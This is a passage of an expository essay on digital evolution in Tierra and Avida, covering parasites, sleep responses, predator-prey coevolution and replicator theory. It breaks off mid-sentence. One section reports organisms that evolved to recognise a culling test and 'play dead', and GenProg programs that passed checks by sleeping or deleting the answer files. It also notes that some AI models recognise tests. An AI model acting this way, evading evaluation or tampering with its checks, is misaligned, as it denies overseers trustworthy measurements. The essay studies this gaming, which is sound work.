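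Cheaters, which were 27 instructions long, exploited the way neighbouring social organisms passed control to each other. A cheater catches the processor as it passes between two social organisms and puts its own address and length in the registers. It then sends the processor on to the second organism, skipping the code that would have measured that organism and corrected the registers, so the social organism's processor copies the cheater. The Messenger article describes the cheater as refusing to give up control, but Ray's flow chart shows that the processor does go back, with altered registers.

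These forms came from more than one run, and their sizes varied. By the time of the 1998 manual, Ray had analysed only one run, of a billion instructions, closely enough to follow the whole arms race. In that run, hosts 79 instructions long gave way to hosts of 69, which shared the soup with parasites of 31. Hyper-parasites of 70 then eliminated the parasites, and hyper-parasites of 61 later replaced those of 70. The two social forms appeared next, and cheaters of 27 invaded last. Each new form depended on the ones before it. A single run cannot show how often evolution would take the same path, or whether new forms would keep coming.

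### How the reaper drove host and parasite cycles

When Ray kept the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite together, their numbers rose and fell in turn, in a pattern that ecologists know from predators and prey. The standard equations for it, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describe the numbers of prey $H$ and predators $P$:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-bHP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=gHP-dP$$

Prey multiply at rate $a$ and die when they meet predators, at a rate set by $b$. Predators multiply by meeting prey, at a rate set by $g$, and otherwise die at rate $d$. When prey are plentiful, predators increase until prey become scarce. Most predators then die, and the prey recover.

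Tierran parasites, however, compete with their hosts for memory rather than eating them. While hosts are common, parasites find copy procedures easily and make few errors. Where the slicer favours small programs, they also multiply faster than the hosts. Every birth in a full soup requires a death, so the growing number of parasites crowds out the hosts. Once hosts are scarce, most parasites have no copy procedure within range. Their searches fail, each failure can move them up the queue, and the reaper kills them. The hosts then refill the space, and the cycle repeats.

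So a rule that removes programs for making errors also kept parasites in check, although nobody had designed it to recognise them. A parasite's 45 instructions produce errors only when it has no host nearby, so whether the reaper treated it as faulty depended on its neighbours as well as its code.

Parasites could also keep a community diverse. Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence allows many competitors to coexist. This result comes from a single comparison.

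### Faster copying, not longer life

Ray expected Tierra's simple environment to favour organisms that use less processor time per copy, and it did. In trials without parasites or mutation, a 79-instruction host coexisted in a stable cycle with a host of either 80 or 81 instructions. A 93-instruction host lost to the 79-instruction one after Tierra had executed about six million instructions. An 89-instruction host lost in less than one million, even though it was shorter than the 93-instruction host, because it executed about 40 per cent more instructions per copy than normal.

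Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, measured the gains in a later version of Tierra with a different instruction set and an ancestor of 82 instructions. Eight runs favoured small programs. Within 400 generations, evolution had produced programs as short as 23 instructions. Two of the evolved programs compare with the ancestor as follows:

| Program | Length | Processor cycles per copy | Cycles per copied instruction | Copying steps in each pass of the loop |
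|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 82 | 688 | 8.39 | 1 |
| Evolved, shorter | 24 | 95 | 3.96 | 2 |
| Evolved, longer | 43 | 143 | 3.33 | 3 |

The last column records a technique that programmers call unrolling a loop. The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, subtracts one from a counter, tests whether the counter has reached zero and jumps back to the start. A loop that repeats the copying and counting steps two or three times before each test spends less of its time on the test and the jump, which copy nothing. This method evolved in four of the eight runs, and also in the original version of Tierra. The longer evolved program takes less time to copy each instruction, but the shorter one still finishes a copy sooner.

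Tierra's organisms became better at persisting, mostly as lineages. Ray notes that vigorous programs lasted longer in the reaper queue, but the innovations whose workings he traced helped organisms make more copies. A parasite needs less processor time to copy itself, while a hyper-parasite or a cheater uses another organism's processor to make its copies. These are all self-preserving behaviours, but none of them requires an organism to act to delay its own death.

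A parasite does no direct harm to the host whose code it runs, so even resistance to parasites protects a host's share of the next generation rather than the host's survival.

### Two communities that died out

A lineage can also evolve in ways that lead to its own extinction. In his longest runs, Ray made each organism's turn proportional to its length, so that size alone gave no advantage. Organisms with about 80 to 90 instructions dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, organisms of about 400 to 800 instructions took over.

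Two of the communities later died, soon after their dominant organisms had grown from 400-odd instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one, a chaotic period left only a few organisms that could still copy themselves, and their offspring were sterile. When those few died, presumably because they had accumulated mutations, no remaining organism could reproduce.

Ray suspects that the genomes had become too long for the mutation rate, which he had not lowered as they grew. If each copied instruction has an independent chance $u$ of an error, a genome of length $L$ copies perfectly with probability

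$$(1-u)^L$$

At one error per 1,000 copied instructions, the top of Tierra's usual range, 92 per cent of copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect. The figure falls to 50 per cent at 700 instructions and to 25 per cent at 1,400. The random flips across the soup do further damage, and they hit longer genomes more often. Not every error is harmful, so these figures don't set an exact limit. Ray also saw another community die abruptly when the mutation rate rose to a high level, as expected if this explanation is right.

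The reaper could not prevent this, because it ranks only the organisms that exist at the moment and kills the one at the top, even if all the others are nearly sterile. Selection had favoured whatever copied well in the short run, regardless of whether this made the community less likely to last.

### Tierra on a network

In the mid-1990s, Ray and his colleagues connected copies of Tierra on many computers so that organisms could move between them. As a safety measure, the organisms still ran only on Tierra's virtual machine. They used whatever processor time the host computers had to spare, which could fall sharply within seconds when someone was using the computer.

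The hand-written network ancestor ran several streams of execution at once, which the researchers compared to cells. One group of streams, the reproductive tissue, copied the program. Another, the sensory tissue, read reports from other computers and compared those computers by processor speed divided by the number of organisms on each. The parent then sent its offspring to the best computer it had found.

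The original reaper kills only to make room, so in this world, if every parent on a computer sent its offspring elsewhere, organisms there could stay alive indefinitely after mutations had ruined their code. The experimenters therefore added a rule that killed any organism that had gone much longer than average without reproducing. They also introduced the "Apocalypse", which periodically killed every organism on one computer. This would eventually wipe out any lineage that stayed on one computer, and lineages that had spread could recolonise the empty machine.

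*Results*, a report on the early network experiments, covers three tests between November 1996 and January 1997. Each lasted a few days and used about 140 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. The sensory tissue did not survive. In the first two tests, organisms simplified it until they just went through the list of computers in order, then lost it. By the end of the second test, they were sending offspring to computers at random. Sensing uses instructions and processor streams that could go to copying, and random dispersal was enough to escape the Apocalypse.

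The experimenters also considered whether an organism could escape the reaper by moving to another computer before it reached the top of the queue. They had seen unexplained bursts of migration that lasted for hours, and suspected that some mutants did nothing but hop between computers. To test this, they wrote a 16-instruction program that picked a random address and went there, and released 100 copies on each of four computers. The extra traffic disappeared in less than ten minutes. Hopping let individual programs avoid the reaper, but some were lost in transit, and the programs made no copies to replace them.

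The sensory tissue failed partly because of the experimenters' own mistakes. The New York Times article *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* reported that the programmer Joseph Hart found bugs in the sensory system, one of which had limited every organism to roughly the first 15 computers on the list, however long the list was. A new run began in November 1997 with the bugs fixed.

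Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that this time the organisms' sensory tissue remained intact indefinitely while much of the rest of the program evolved. Organisms that only reproduced had tended to expand to the limit of 256 streams, but those with working senses kept their sensory and reproductive tissues small, at between 4 and 32 streams each. Several times, a gene had two copies, one active in each tissue, and the copies gradually diverged. The organisms also evolved many different ways of choosing a computer for themselves or their offspring.

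Of all Tierra's organisms, these came closest to looking after themselves in the everyday sense, because they used information about their surroundings to find better places to live. But the experimenters had written the first sensory tissue by hand, so the run shows that selection can maintain and modify such an ability, not that it can create one. Ray told the New York Times that the experimenters had met their first goal, the survival of organisms with more than one cell type, but that it was too early to tell whether they would reach the second, a large increase in complexity.

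## How did digital organisms evade a test meant to remove them?

In an experiment with Avida, Charles Ofria added a culling test, a check that removes organisms with an unwanted trait. The test killed programs for copying themselves faster than their parents did, whereas Tierra's reaper killed programs to make room for new ones, regardless of their copying speed. Ofria's organisms evolved two ways to pass the test while still getting faster.

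### How Avida's organisms earn processor time

Tierra's organisms can run one another's code, but Avida gives each organism its own memory and simulated processor, and by default no other organism can read, change or run anything there. Parasites that borrow a neighbour's copy procedure therefore cannot arise, and an organism has to speed up its copying by itself.

Avida rewards an organism with a faster processor for performing any of nine logical operations. The organism can read 32-bit numbers from its environment, work on them bit by bit and output a result, and it earns the reward if the result matches one of the operations on those inputs. For instance, AND gives a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1, and EQU gives a 1 wherever the two inputs have the same bit.

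Avida's only built-in logical operation is NAND, which is AND with every bit of the result reversed, so the organisms have to build the others from it. Covert (2010), in the dissertation *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, reports that the usual reward for performing an operation is to multiply the organism's speed by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of NAND steps the operation needs. AND takes two steps and so multiplies the speed by 4, and EQU, the hardest, takes five.

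Avida hands out processor time in rounds, with an average of 30 instructions per organism in each round. An organism's share is proportional to its merit $M$, the number that the rewards multiply. Its gestation time $G$ is the number of instructions it executes to produce one offspring. Avida estimates its replication rate, or fitness, as

$$f=\frac{M}{G}$$

An organism with a merit of 10 runs twice as fast as one with a merit of 5, but if it also needs twice as many instructions per offspring, the two reproduce at the same rate. A lineage can therefore reproduce faster by shortening its copying procedure or by performing more tasks.

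An experimenter can also measure an organism's merit and gestation time by running it alone on a separate processor identical to those in the population. Covert calls this processor the Test CPU. The experimenter can use it to test newborns before they join the population, though testing every newborn slows Avida considerably.

### Ofria's test and the numbers that gave it away

As Lehman and colleagues tell the story, Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutation rates are high. Such organisms can benefit from performing tasks, which speeds up their replication, or from becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study the second effect separately, so he tried to stop replication rates from rising:

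1. Avida paused every time a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida eliminated it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Their measured rate was then zero, no faster than any parent's, so they passed the test. In the population, they received other numbers, performed their tasks and replicated faster than their ancestors had.

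The science writer Carl Zimmer gave an earlier account in Discover (2005), based on an interview with Ofria. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test. A mutant that did this would earn no reward for its tasks, so even if it kept copying itself, it would look no faster than its parent and would also pass the test.

Neither account describes the instructions involved, but ordinary mutations could have produced this behavior in two steps, even though the test killed every mutant that showed an improvement. First, a mutation makes an organism's copying depend on a number it has read, so that it stops copying for a few inputs, including those used in the test. This mutant is no faster than its parent, so it passes. Later, one of its descendants acquires a mutation that lets it perform a new task. The descendant also stops copying during the test,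 so its improvement is not detected.

The first mutation might be rare, since it brings no benefit by itself. But once a lineage has it, the same response hides every later improvement, because the test always supplies the same numbers. An organism that also responded this way to many other inputs would have fewer offspring in the population, so selection would favour a narrower response.

The test may even have helped to preserve the response. If Avida compared a mutant's result with its parent's result in the same test, a fast mutant that lost the response would look much faster than its parent. Avida would then kill it and leave the mutants that still stopped.

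### Random inputs and part-time work

Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment, so that organisms could not recognize the test by particular numbers. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms had begun to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

Avida's programs behave almost deterministically, so the randomness probably came from their inputs. For example, an organism that performs a task only when its first input is odd will perform it about half the time, so it has about a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test without showing that it can do the task.

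A simple calculation shows why a population would come to contain such organisms. The numbers are invented and do not come from Ofria's experiment. Suppose that a mutation makes an organism perform a speed-doubling task half the time. Half of these mutants perform it in the test and die. The rest join the population, where they run at double speed half the time and at normal speed otherwise, so they leave on average 1.5 times as many descendants per generation as unmutated organisms. Compared with the descendants of one unmutated organism, the expected number of descendants of one such mutant after $n$ generations is

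$$0.5\times 1.5^n$$

This is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after one generation and 1.125 after two. By the second generation, then, the mutants' faster replication has more than made up for their losses in the test. If the organism performs the task a fraction $p$ of the time, the expression becomes $(1-p)(1+p)^n$, which gives the following relative numbers:

| Share of the time the task is performed | Chance of passing the test | After 2 generations | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
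|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.09 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.13 | 3.80 | 28.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.36 | 2.48 | 61.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the test reliably removes only organisms that perform the task every time. An organism that performs it 90 per cent of the time will probably die in the test, but if it survives, its lineage grows almost as fast as it would if it always performed the task.

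The calculation assumes that Avida tests only new mutants, as Lehman and colleagues describe. Avida never tests an exact copy of a surviving mutant, so the lineage risks removal only once and then keeps the mutation's benefit. The calculation also leaves out further mutations, each of which would trigger another test.

Testing each mutant ten times would not solve the problem. Only one in 1,024 of the mutants that perform half the time would pass all ten tests, but on average the descendants of those few would make up for the losses by the eighteenth generation.

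Testing every newborn, mutant or not, would work better. Each generation would then multiply the relative number by $(1-p)(1+p)=1-p^2$, which is below 1, so the trait would die out. But this holds only for small rewards. If a task multiplies speed by 4 and the organism performs it half the time, its average speed is 2.5 times normal. Even if the test removes half of every generation, the relative number still grows by a factor of 1.25, so the trait spreads.

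Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

Under this rule, organisms had no separate test environment to respond to. They also could no longer escape by performing a task half the time, because the extra speed would show up in the lineage's replication rate. Faster replication helps an organism spread only if it happens in the population, and Ofria was now measuring it there. His earlier tests had predicted the replication rate from a brief sample of behaviour, so organisms could escape removal if their behaviour in the sample was unrepresentative.

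### How good is the evidence?

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, including Ofria, so this account is first-hand, and according to the paper the collection was fact-checked. But the organisers were choosing "greatest hits", so the collection cannot show how common such results are.

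Neither the account nor *Discover* gives the number of populations Ofria ran, how many of them evolved to stop in the test, or how many generations this took. Ofria was telling the story in *Discover* thirteen years before the collection appeared, with the same central point about the test's input numbers. Because both versions come from him, the earlier one does not independently confirm the later one. The *Discover* version ends with the organisms recognising the test and does not mention random inputs, part-time performance or the final fix.

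The two versions differ on whether the organisms stopped replicating or only stopped processing numbers, which affects what rule would have removed them. A rule that also killed mutants with a replication rate of zero would have removed organisms that stopped replicating, but not those that kept replicating and only stopped processing numbers.

In a fuller study, Covert used the Test CPU to block harmful, neutral or lethal mutations. He ran 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms for each version of the experiment, plus 50 unaltered populations for comparison, each for about 45,000 generations. Populations that could not acquire harmful mutations ended up significantly less fit than the unaltered ones, apparently because some harmful mutations are steps towards later improvements.

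Covert also sterilised organisms whose mutations made them copy themselves inaccurately. Their offspring could otherwise have differed from them in ways that the experiment's controlled mutations did not account for, which would have interfered with his attempts to block one class of mutation. An experimenter who tests organisms at birth therefore has to consider what they will produce later as well as how they behave in the test.

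A single case is enough to show that digital organisms can evolve to evade a test, and Ofria's story is credible as such a case. Avida's organisms read their inputs and can act on them, so they are well able to respond to particular numbers. Measuring how readily this response evolves would require comparing matched sets of populations, some with fixed test inputs, some with random inputs and some with lineage tracking, and counting how many populations in each set got faster.

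### "Playing dead" without a motive

Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms were in effect "playing dead" in front of a predator. In *Discover*, Ofria imagines them thinking, "Let's play dead." The phrase describes their behavior well, because they became inactive when activity would have got them killed, but it is misleading if taken as a motive.

No organism could have learned from experience to evade the test. Each mutant was tested once, when it was new, and those that failed were removed before they could reproduce. A mutant that stopped replicating during the test was following code it already had, most of it inherited from ancestors that had passed. It did not have to know that the test existed or what would happen if it failed.

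The part-time performers are even harder to explain as organisms trying to save themselves. A mutant that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of dying in the test, and it would be safer if it never performed the task. Selection still favours such mutants because the survivors leave enough extra offspring to outweigh the deaths. This behaviour preserves the lineage, but it is not evidence that any organism had a goal of surviving.

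Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some recent AI models can also recognise tests. But developers train these models mainly by repeatedly adjusting the weights of a single network, whereas Ofria's organisms changed as many separate programs died and new ones were born.

### Programs that slept and programs that deleted the answers

Two other cases in the same collection involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. GenProg makes altered copies of a program, runs them against human-written tests, and produces more offspring from the copies that pass more tests. It has an explicit fitness function, whereas Ofria's test only removed some organisms. Some of GenProg's early repairs were useless, but Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, look back on it as proof that software can generate useful repairs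 for non-trivial faults.

In one project, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, in case it got stuck in an endless loop. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program sits idle, so it uses no processor time and never reaches the limit.

In another case, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files, and programs received full marks when the files were missing. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes the same kind of repair, in which a program deletes the trusted output and produces nothing. With Weimer's slides, both cases are a little better documented than Ofria's,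 but they also lack run counts.

The sleeping programs resemble Ofria's first evaders because both tests penalised too much activity, so an inactive program could pass. Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. That check would have exposed the gap in Ofria's first test, which let an organism stay if it did nothing. Killing such organisms would probably have done little harm to his experiment, because Covert found that blocking lethal mutations, which leave an organism unable to replicate, made no significant difference to the fitness his populations reached.

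The program that deleted the files is less like Ofria's organisms. According to Lehman and colleagues, its peers also got perfect scores, so its code gained no advantage over theirs. Deleting the files had broken the measurement for every program, so selection could no longer favor good repairs over bad ones. Ofria's test still removed ordinary fast mutants, so organisms that could get past it had an advantage.

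GenProg's programs also did not need to recognise a test. A program that sleeps forever does so wherever it runs, and anyone who tries to use it will soon notice. Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test than in the population, so he could discover the problem only by comparing the two.

More thorough tests often led GenProg to better repairs. Weimer gives the example of a small web server with a security hole in the feature that receives data from users. None of the researchers' five tests of the server's normal behaviour covered that feature, and GenProg closed the hole by removing the feature. When they added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. Ofria also improved his test by randomising its inputs, but his organisms could still pass by chance.

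## What other ways of staying alive have digital organisms evolved?

Ofria built his culling test to study how organisms become less vulnerable to harmful mutations. He also took part in an Avida experiment that studied this more directly by making fast organisms compete with sturdy ones. Two other Avida studies exposed organisms to different dangers, a shrinking food supply and predators. All three Avida studies produced organisms that were better at persisting, but the organisms behaved differently when the danger was present only in some cases.

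### Survival of the flattest

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over a fitness landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible genome, its height is how fast that genome replicates, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. If a genome is on a high, narrow peak, most of its mutated offspring land much lower, so they replicate slowly or not at all. Mutations do less harm on a lower, flatter peak, where many mutated offspring replicate about as fast as their parent.

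Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, use a simple case to show when the flatter peak wins. They assume that every mutation is either harmless or lethal. A strain then grows at the rate $\sigma Q$, where $\sigma$ is the speed at which its members copy themselves and $Q$ is the share of their offspring that can reproduce. Suppose that one mutation in ten is harmless in strain A and one in five in strain B, but A copies itself 1.5 times as fast. If a share $m$ of all offspring carry a mutation, the growth rates are

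$$\sigma_A Q_A = 1.5\,(1-0.9m),\qquad \sigma_B Q_B = 1-0.8m$$

| Share of offspring with a mutation | Growth rate of A (fast, fragile) | Growth rate of B (slow, sturdy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

B overtakes A once about 91 per cent of offspring carry a mutation. B's members still copy themselves more slowly than A's, but twice as many of their mutated offspring survive.

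An offspring can also carry several mutations. To allow for this, Wilke and Adami set $Q=e^{-\alpha\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the average number of mutations per offspring and $\alpha$ is larger for more fragile genomes. The two strains grow equally fast when

$$\mu=\frac{\ln(\sigma_A/\sigma_B)}{\alpha_A-\alpha_B}$$

If A is 10 per cent faster and $\alpha$ is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, then B wins when there are more than about 0.48 mutations per offspring.

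Wilke and Adami had tested the idea in Avida with Ofria, Lenski and an undergraduate, Jia Lan Wang. Caltech announced the result in 2001 as "survival of the flattest". The researchers took 40 ancestors and evolved two strains from each for 1,000 generations, in environments that differed only in mutation rate, which was four times higher in one. In 12 of the pairs, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its partner, and in two of these it was more than ten times as fast. When the strains in each of these 12 pairs competed at various mutation rates, the faster strain always won at low rates and died out at high ones.

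Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*. Avida gives each organism a random starting fitness so that they don't all try to use the processor at once. The original experiment had reused one set of these values for every contest between the same two strains. When Comas and colleagues drew new values each time, in populations of the original size, the average mutation rate at which the sturdy strain took over rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 per copy. One of the 12 pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. Slow, sturdy strains could still beat fast ones, but generally only at higher mutation rates than in the original experiment.

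In these contests, both strains started with many members. A sturdy strain would normally start as a single slow mutant surrounded by faster organisms. Wilke had found in simulated RNA populations that such a mutant had a chance of taking over as long as its descendants would eventually outgrow the established strain. According to Wilke and Adami, the mutant's own copying speed has little effect on that chance.

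The researchers did not have a good explanation of what makes a digital genome robust. Genomes don't need to be padded with unused code, because organisms with fixed-length genomes also became more robust, usually by giving up some copying speed. The researchers suggested that the genomes gained redundancy and lost highly optimised functions.

A sturdy genome alone doesn't show that selection rewarded sturdiness. LaBar and Adami found that small populations tend to end up on fitness peaks where slightly harmful mutations are rare, because they can't maintain their fitness anywhere else. The experiment with 40 ancestors gives better evidence of selection, because sturdy strains beat fast ones in direct competition.

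In this experiment, copying errors threatened the viability of an organism's offspring but did not harm the parent. A robust organism does not need to detect these errors or change its behaviour. Its protection comes from how its code is arranged, and would remain even if mutations stopped.

### Sleeping through a shortage

In *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms*, Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria used a version of Avida in which organisms store energy. They gain energy by completing any of five logical tasks and use it to execute instructions. An organism with more energy runs faster. When an organism reproduces, it gives half its energy to its offspring, which goes into a random cell of the grid and kills any organism already there.

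The organisms could earn energy by performing tasks only while a resource was present. A "day" lasted 256 time steps and a "year" lasted 500 days. In the first year, the resource was present all day. Each following year, the researchers shortened its daily presence by 6.25 per cent of a day. After 16 reductions it was gone, and the populations were certain to die once they had used up their stored energy.

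The researchers also added instructions for reading the time, sensing the resource and sleeping. There were four sleep instructions, which lasted 10, 20, 40 or 80 times as long as an ordinary instruction but used only a hundredth of the energy. An organism that slept through a shortage could therefore save energy for when the resource came back. Evolution still had to assemble these instructions into something useful. In one run it produced this loop:

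1. Mark the current place in the program.
2. Sleep.
3. Sense how much of the resource is present.
4. If there is none, jump back to the mark and sleep again. Otherwise, continue with the rest of the program.

In 37 of 50 runs, the organisms evolved a cycle of sleeping and waking that followed the availability of the resource. In one population of 3,600, on a day when the resource was present for the first 112 steps, 3 per cent of the organisms were asleep at step 64, 58.6 per cent at step 180, and about 5 per cent at the end of the day. This response was unusually strong. Averaged over all 50 runs, the daily peak was a little above 10 per cent. In another 50 runs, with the resource always present, the number of sleepers stayed fairly steady through the day.

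Some organisms went to sleep just before the resource disappeared and began preparing data for their tasks just before it returned. The resource sensor reports only the current level, so they could not have used it to predict these changes. They probably used the time instruction or had evolved a routine that happened to fit the length of the day. Either method would work only because the shortages were regular.

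Sleeping put an organism at a disadvantage, because it makes no copies while asleep and others that continue to reproduce may overwrite it. To find out whether selection opposed sleeping, Beckmann and colleagues repeated the shrinking-resource runs but replaced the sleep instructions with one that did nothing except take a single processor cycle and use the normal amount of energy. Organisms carried and executed significantly more of these inert instructions than they had sleep instructions, so selection had been removing sleep instructions from genomes even as cycles of sleep evolved.

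Sleep became useful as the resource grew scarcer, because there was less to gain from staying awake. During the first half of the runs, organisms carried many more sleep instructions than they executed. The gap then narrowed until the two numbers were almost equal, and the longer sleeps became more common.

The threat was a loss of resources. Sleep conserved an organism's energy but did not protect it from being overwritten. In the loop above, the response depended on sensing the shortage, since the organism stayed in the loop only while its sensor detected no resource.

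### Prey that evolved alongside predators

Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, studied a danger that could itself evolve. They put nine identical organisms in a 251-by-251 grid of cells, where food grew back after it was eaten. The organisms wandered at random, trying to eat and reproduce. Once an organism had the ten units of food it needed, it reproduced with a single instruction, so there was no copying loop for evolution to shorten, as there had been in Tierra.

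Mutation could insert an attack instruction into a genome. An organism that used it to kill the organism it was facing gained a tenth of the food its victim had eaten. Avida then classed the killer as a predator. Predators could not eat the food in the grid and had to kill several prey for each offspring. Avida blocked kills whenever fewer than 700 prey remained, to keep the prey from dying out. When an attack failed, the target still lost a tenth of its stored food.

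Organisms also had sensors that could distinguish food, predators and prey in an area extending ten cells ahead. But the sensors were useless until an organism evolved code to control them and act on the results.

Wagner and colleagues ran 30 trials in which predators could evolve and 30 in which they could not, each for about 19,500 prey generations. By the end, 9.4 per cent of the instructions executed by prey that had evolved with predators used sensor information, compared with 5.0 per cent for prey that had evolved without them. They call this measure "behavioral intelligence", though it reflects how much the organisms used their sensors, not how well. Adding obstacles to the grid had no detectable effect on this percentage.

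In 27 of the 30 trials with predators, the prey also settled into moving a lot and turning relatively little, a pattern that never appeared in the trials without predators. Changing direction still helped the prey escape, because predators could not see behind themselves.

To test whether the prey had become harder to catch, the researchers saved the populations every 50,000 time steps. They then put predators from the middle of each run among prey from earlier and later in the same run, with mutation switched off. The predators attacked successfully most often against the earliest prey and least often against the latest. Because predators were improving too, watching only predators and prey from the same moment could have hidden an improvement in either one.

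When the predators were removed, fully evolved prey moved about 21 per cent less, which suggests that some of their movement was a response to predators. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 41 per cent, and removing predators may also have changed how crowded the prey were. Leaving the predators in place but preventing the prey from sensing them would have tested the role of sensing more directly.

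Wagner and colleagues blinded prey to food by altering their sensors so that they never detected it. The fitness of prey that had evolved with predators fell by 9.8 per cent, while that of the other prey changed by less than 1 per cent. The prey that had evolved with predators had therefore come to rely on their sensors for finding food as well.

Prey that had evolved with predators had an advantage even in worlds without them. Wagner and colleagues made each population that had evolved with predators compete against each one that had evolved without them, in new worlds that had no predators. After 200 generations, the populations that had evolved with predators were in the majority in a median of 23.5 of their 30 contests, compared with 7 for the others. The researchers think that code for sensing and fleeing from predators became part of new code for sensing and fetching food.

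The main threat to the prey was being killed, though they also lost some food in failed attacks. Their defence depended partly on sensing, but probably not entirely, because for part of the runs successful attacks became rarer even though the prey's use of sensor information barely changed. Moving differently can make an organism harder to catch whether or not it has noticed the predator.

### When does a response to danger evolve?

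Organisms evolved to respond to shortages and predators because these dangers came and went during an organism's life, and the organism could protect itself by responding. A sleep cycle brought no benefit if the resource was always present. When the resource was often absent, an organism that checked for it could save energy and still be awake when tasks earned rewards.

Mutation, by contrast, gave the organisms little to respond to. Each strain evolved at a constant mutation rate, and its members could not prevent an error once they had detected it, so selection could only favour genomes that tolerated errors better. Organisms in Tierra could also do little about the reaper, because it killed them mostly in order of age.

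Organisms that can sense something don't necessarily evolve a response to it. Wagner's organisms could detect obstacles, but obstacles did not increase their use of sensors. In the first network version of Tierra, organisms lost their working senses when random dispersal worked well enough. The benefit of a response has to outweigh the instructions and time it requires, and an unconditional habit, such as moving more, may require less of both.

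Beckmann and colleagues provided instructions for sensing and sleeping, and Wagner and colleagues provided sensors that could tell a predator from other prey. The organisms evolved code that connected a sensor reading to an action. Ofria's organisms had similarly evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the culling test's input numbers.

Such a connection can be very simple. The sleep loop has five instructions and tests one number. It responds to a shortage that could eventually kill the organism, but nothing in it represents death.

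## Does selection for survival protect the organism or its code?

Selection produced both robust genomes, which protect an organism's offspring from copying errors, and sleep cycles, which save energy for the organism itself. Predicting which kind of protection will evolve requires distinguishing between what is passed down through generations and what lives and dies. The biologist Richard Dawkins drew this distinction in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and developed it in 1982.

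### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing, such as an animal's body, that houses replicators and helps them multiply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three properties: longevity, fecundity and accurate copying. Longevity here refers to the survival of copies rather than of any physical object. A gene loses half its material each time a cell divides, but its sequence endures in its copies.

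In sexual species, chromosomes swap segments, so only short stretches of DNA stay intact for many generations. Dawkins was willing to treat an asexual organism's whole genome as one replicator. He would not count the organism itself as a replicator, partly because it does not pass on changes to its body, such as a lizard's lost tail.

He also distinguished germ-line replicators from dead-end ones. DNA in a chicken's egg can have an endless line of descendants, while the same sequence in the chicken's wing dies with the bird. A trait that sacrifices wing cells can therefore spread if it helps the copies in the eggs.

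Dawkins concluded that adaptations exist for the good of replicators, because nothing else lasts long enough to benefit over evolutionary time. If he is right, selection preserves an animal only to the extent that its survival helps its genes multiply.

### Interactors and levels of selection

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull proposed replacing "vehicle" with "interactor", because he thought "vehicle" suggested a passive container built and steered by its genes. An interactor is anything that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators multiply more than others. It can be active, need not contain its replicators, and can be any size, from a stretch of DNA to a group of animals.

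The main objection to Dawkins is that selection can act at several of these levels, and knowing what is copied does not tell us which. In its entry on levels of selection, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four questions that biologists have often run together:

- What does selection act on directly?
- What passes on its structure?
- What benefits in the long run?
- What has the adaptations that result?

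Dawkins asks what benefits from adaptations in the long run, and he treats adaptations as belonging to whatever that is. He accepts that selection acts on vehicles, and calls the survival of replicators and the selection of vehicles two aspects of one process. Many of the biologists he argued against were asking what selection acts on, so his argument does not refute them.

A group can also benefit from a trait that didn't evolve for that purpose. In Ray's soup, parasites allowed more sizes of host to coexist, but they had spread because copying them took little computation. The biologist John Maynard Smith held that groups evolve traits for their own survival only if they are isolated enough for new groups to resemble the groups that produced them. Ray's communities didn't produce offspring communities, so there was no selection for communities that would avoid dying out.

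### Two early copies or two late ones

Suppose that type A copies itself in rounds 5 and 10 and then dies, while type B copies itself in rounds 1 and 2 and then dies. Nothing else kills them and memory is unlimited. Each individual leaves two offspring, and A lives five times as long. As in Godfrey-Smith's example, the growth factor per round, $\lambda$, comes from

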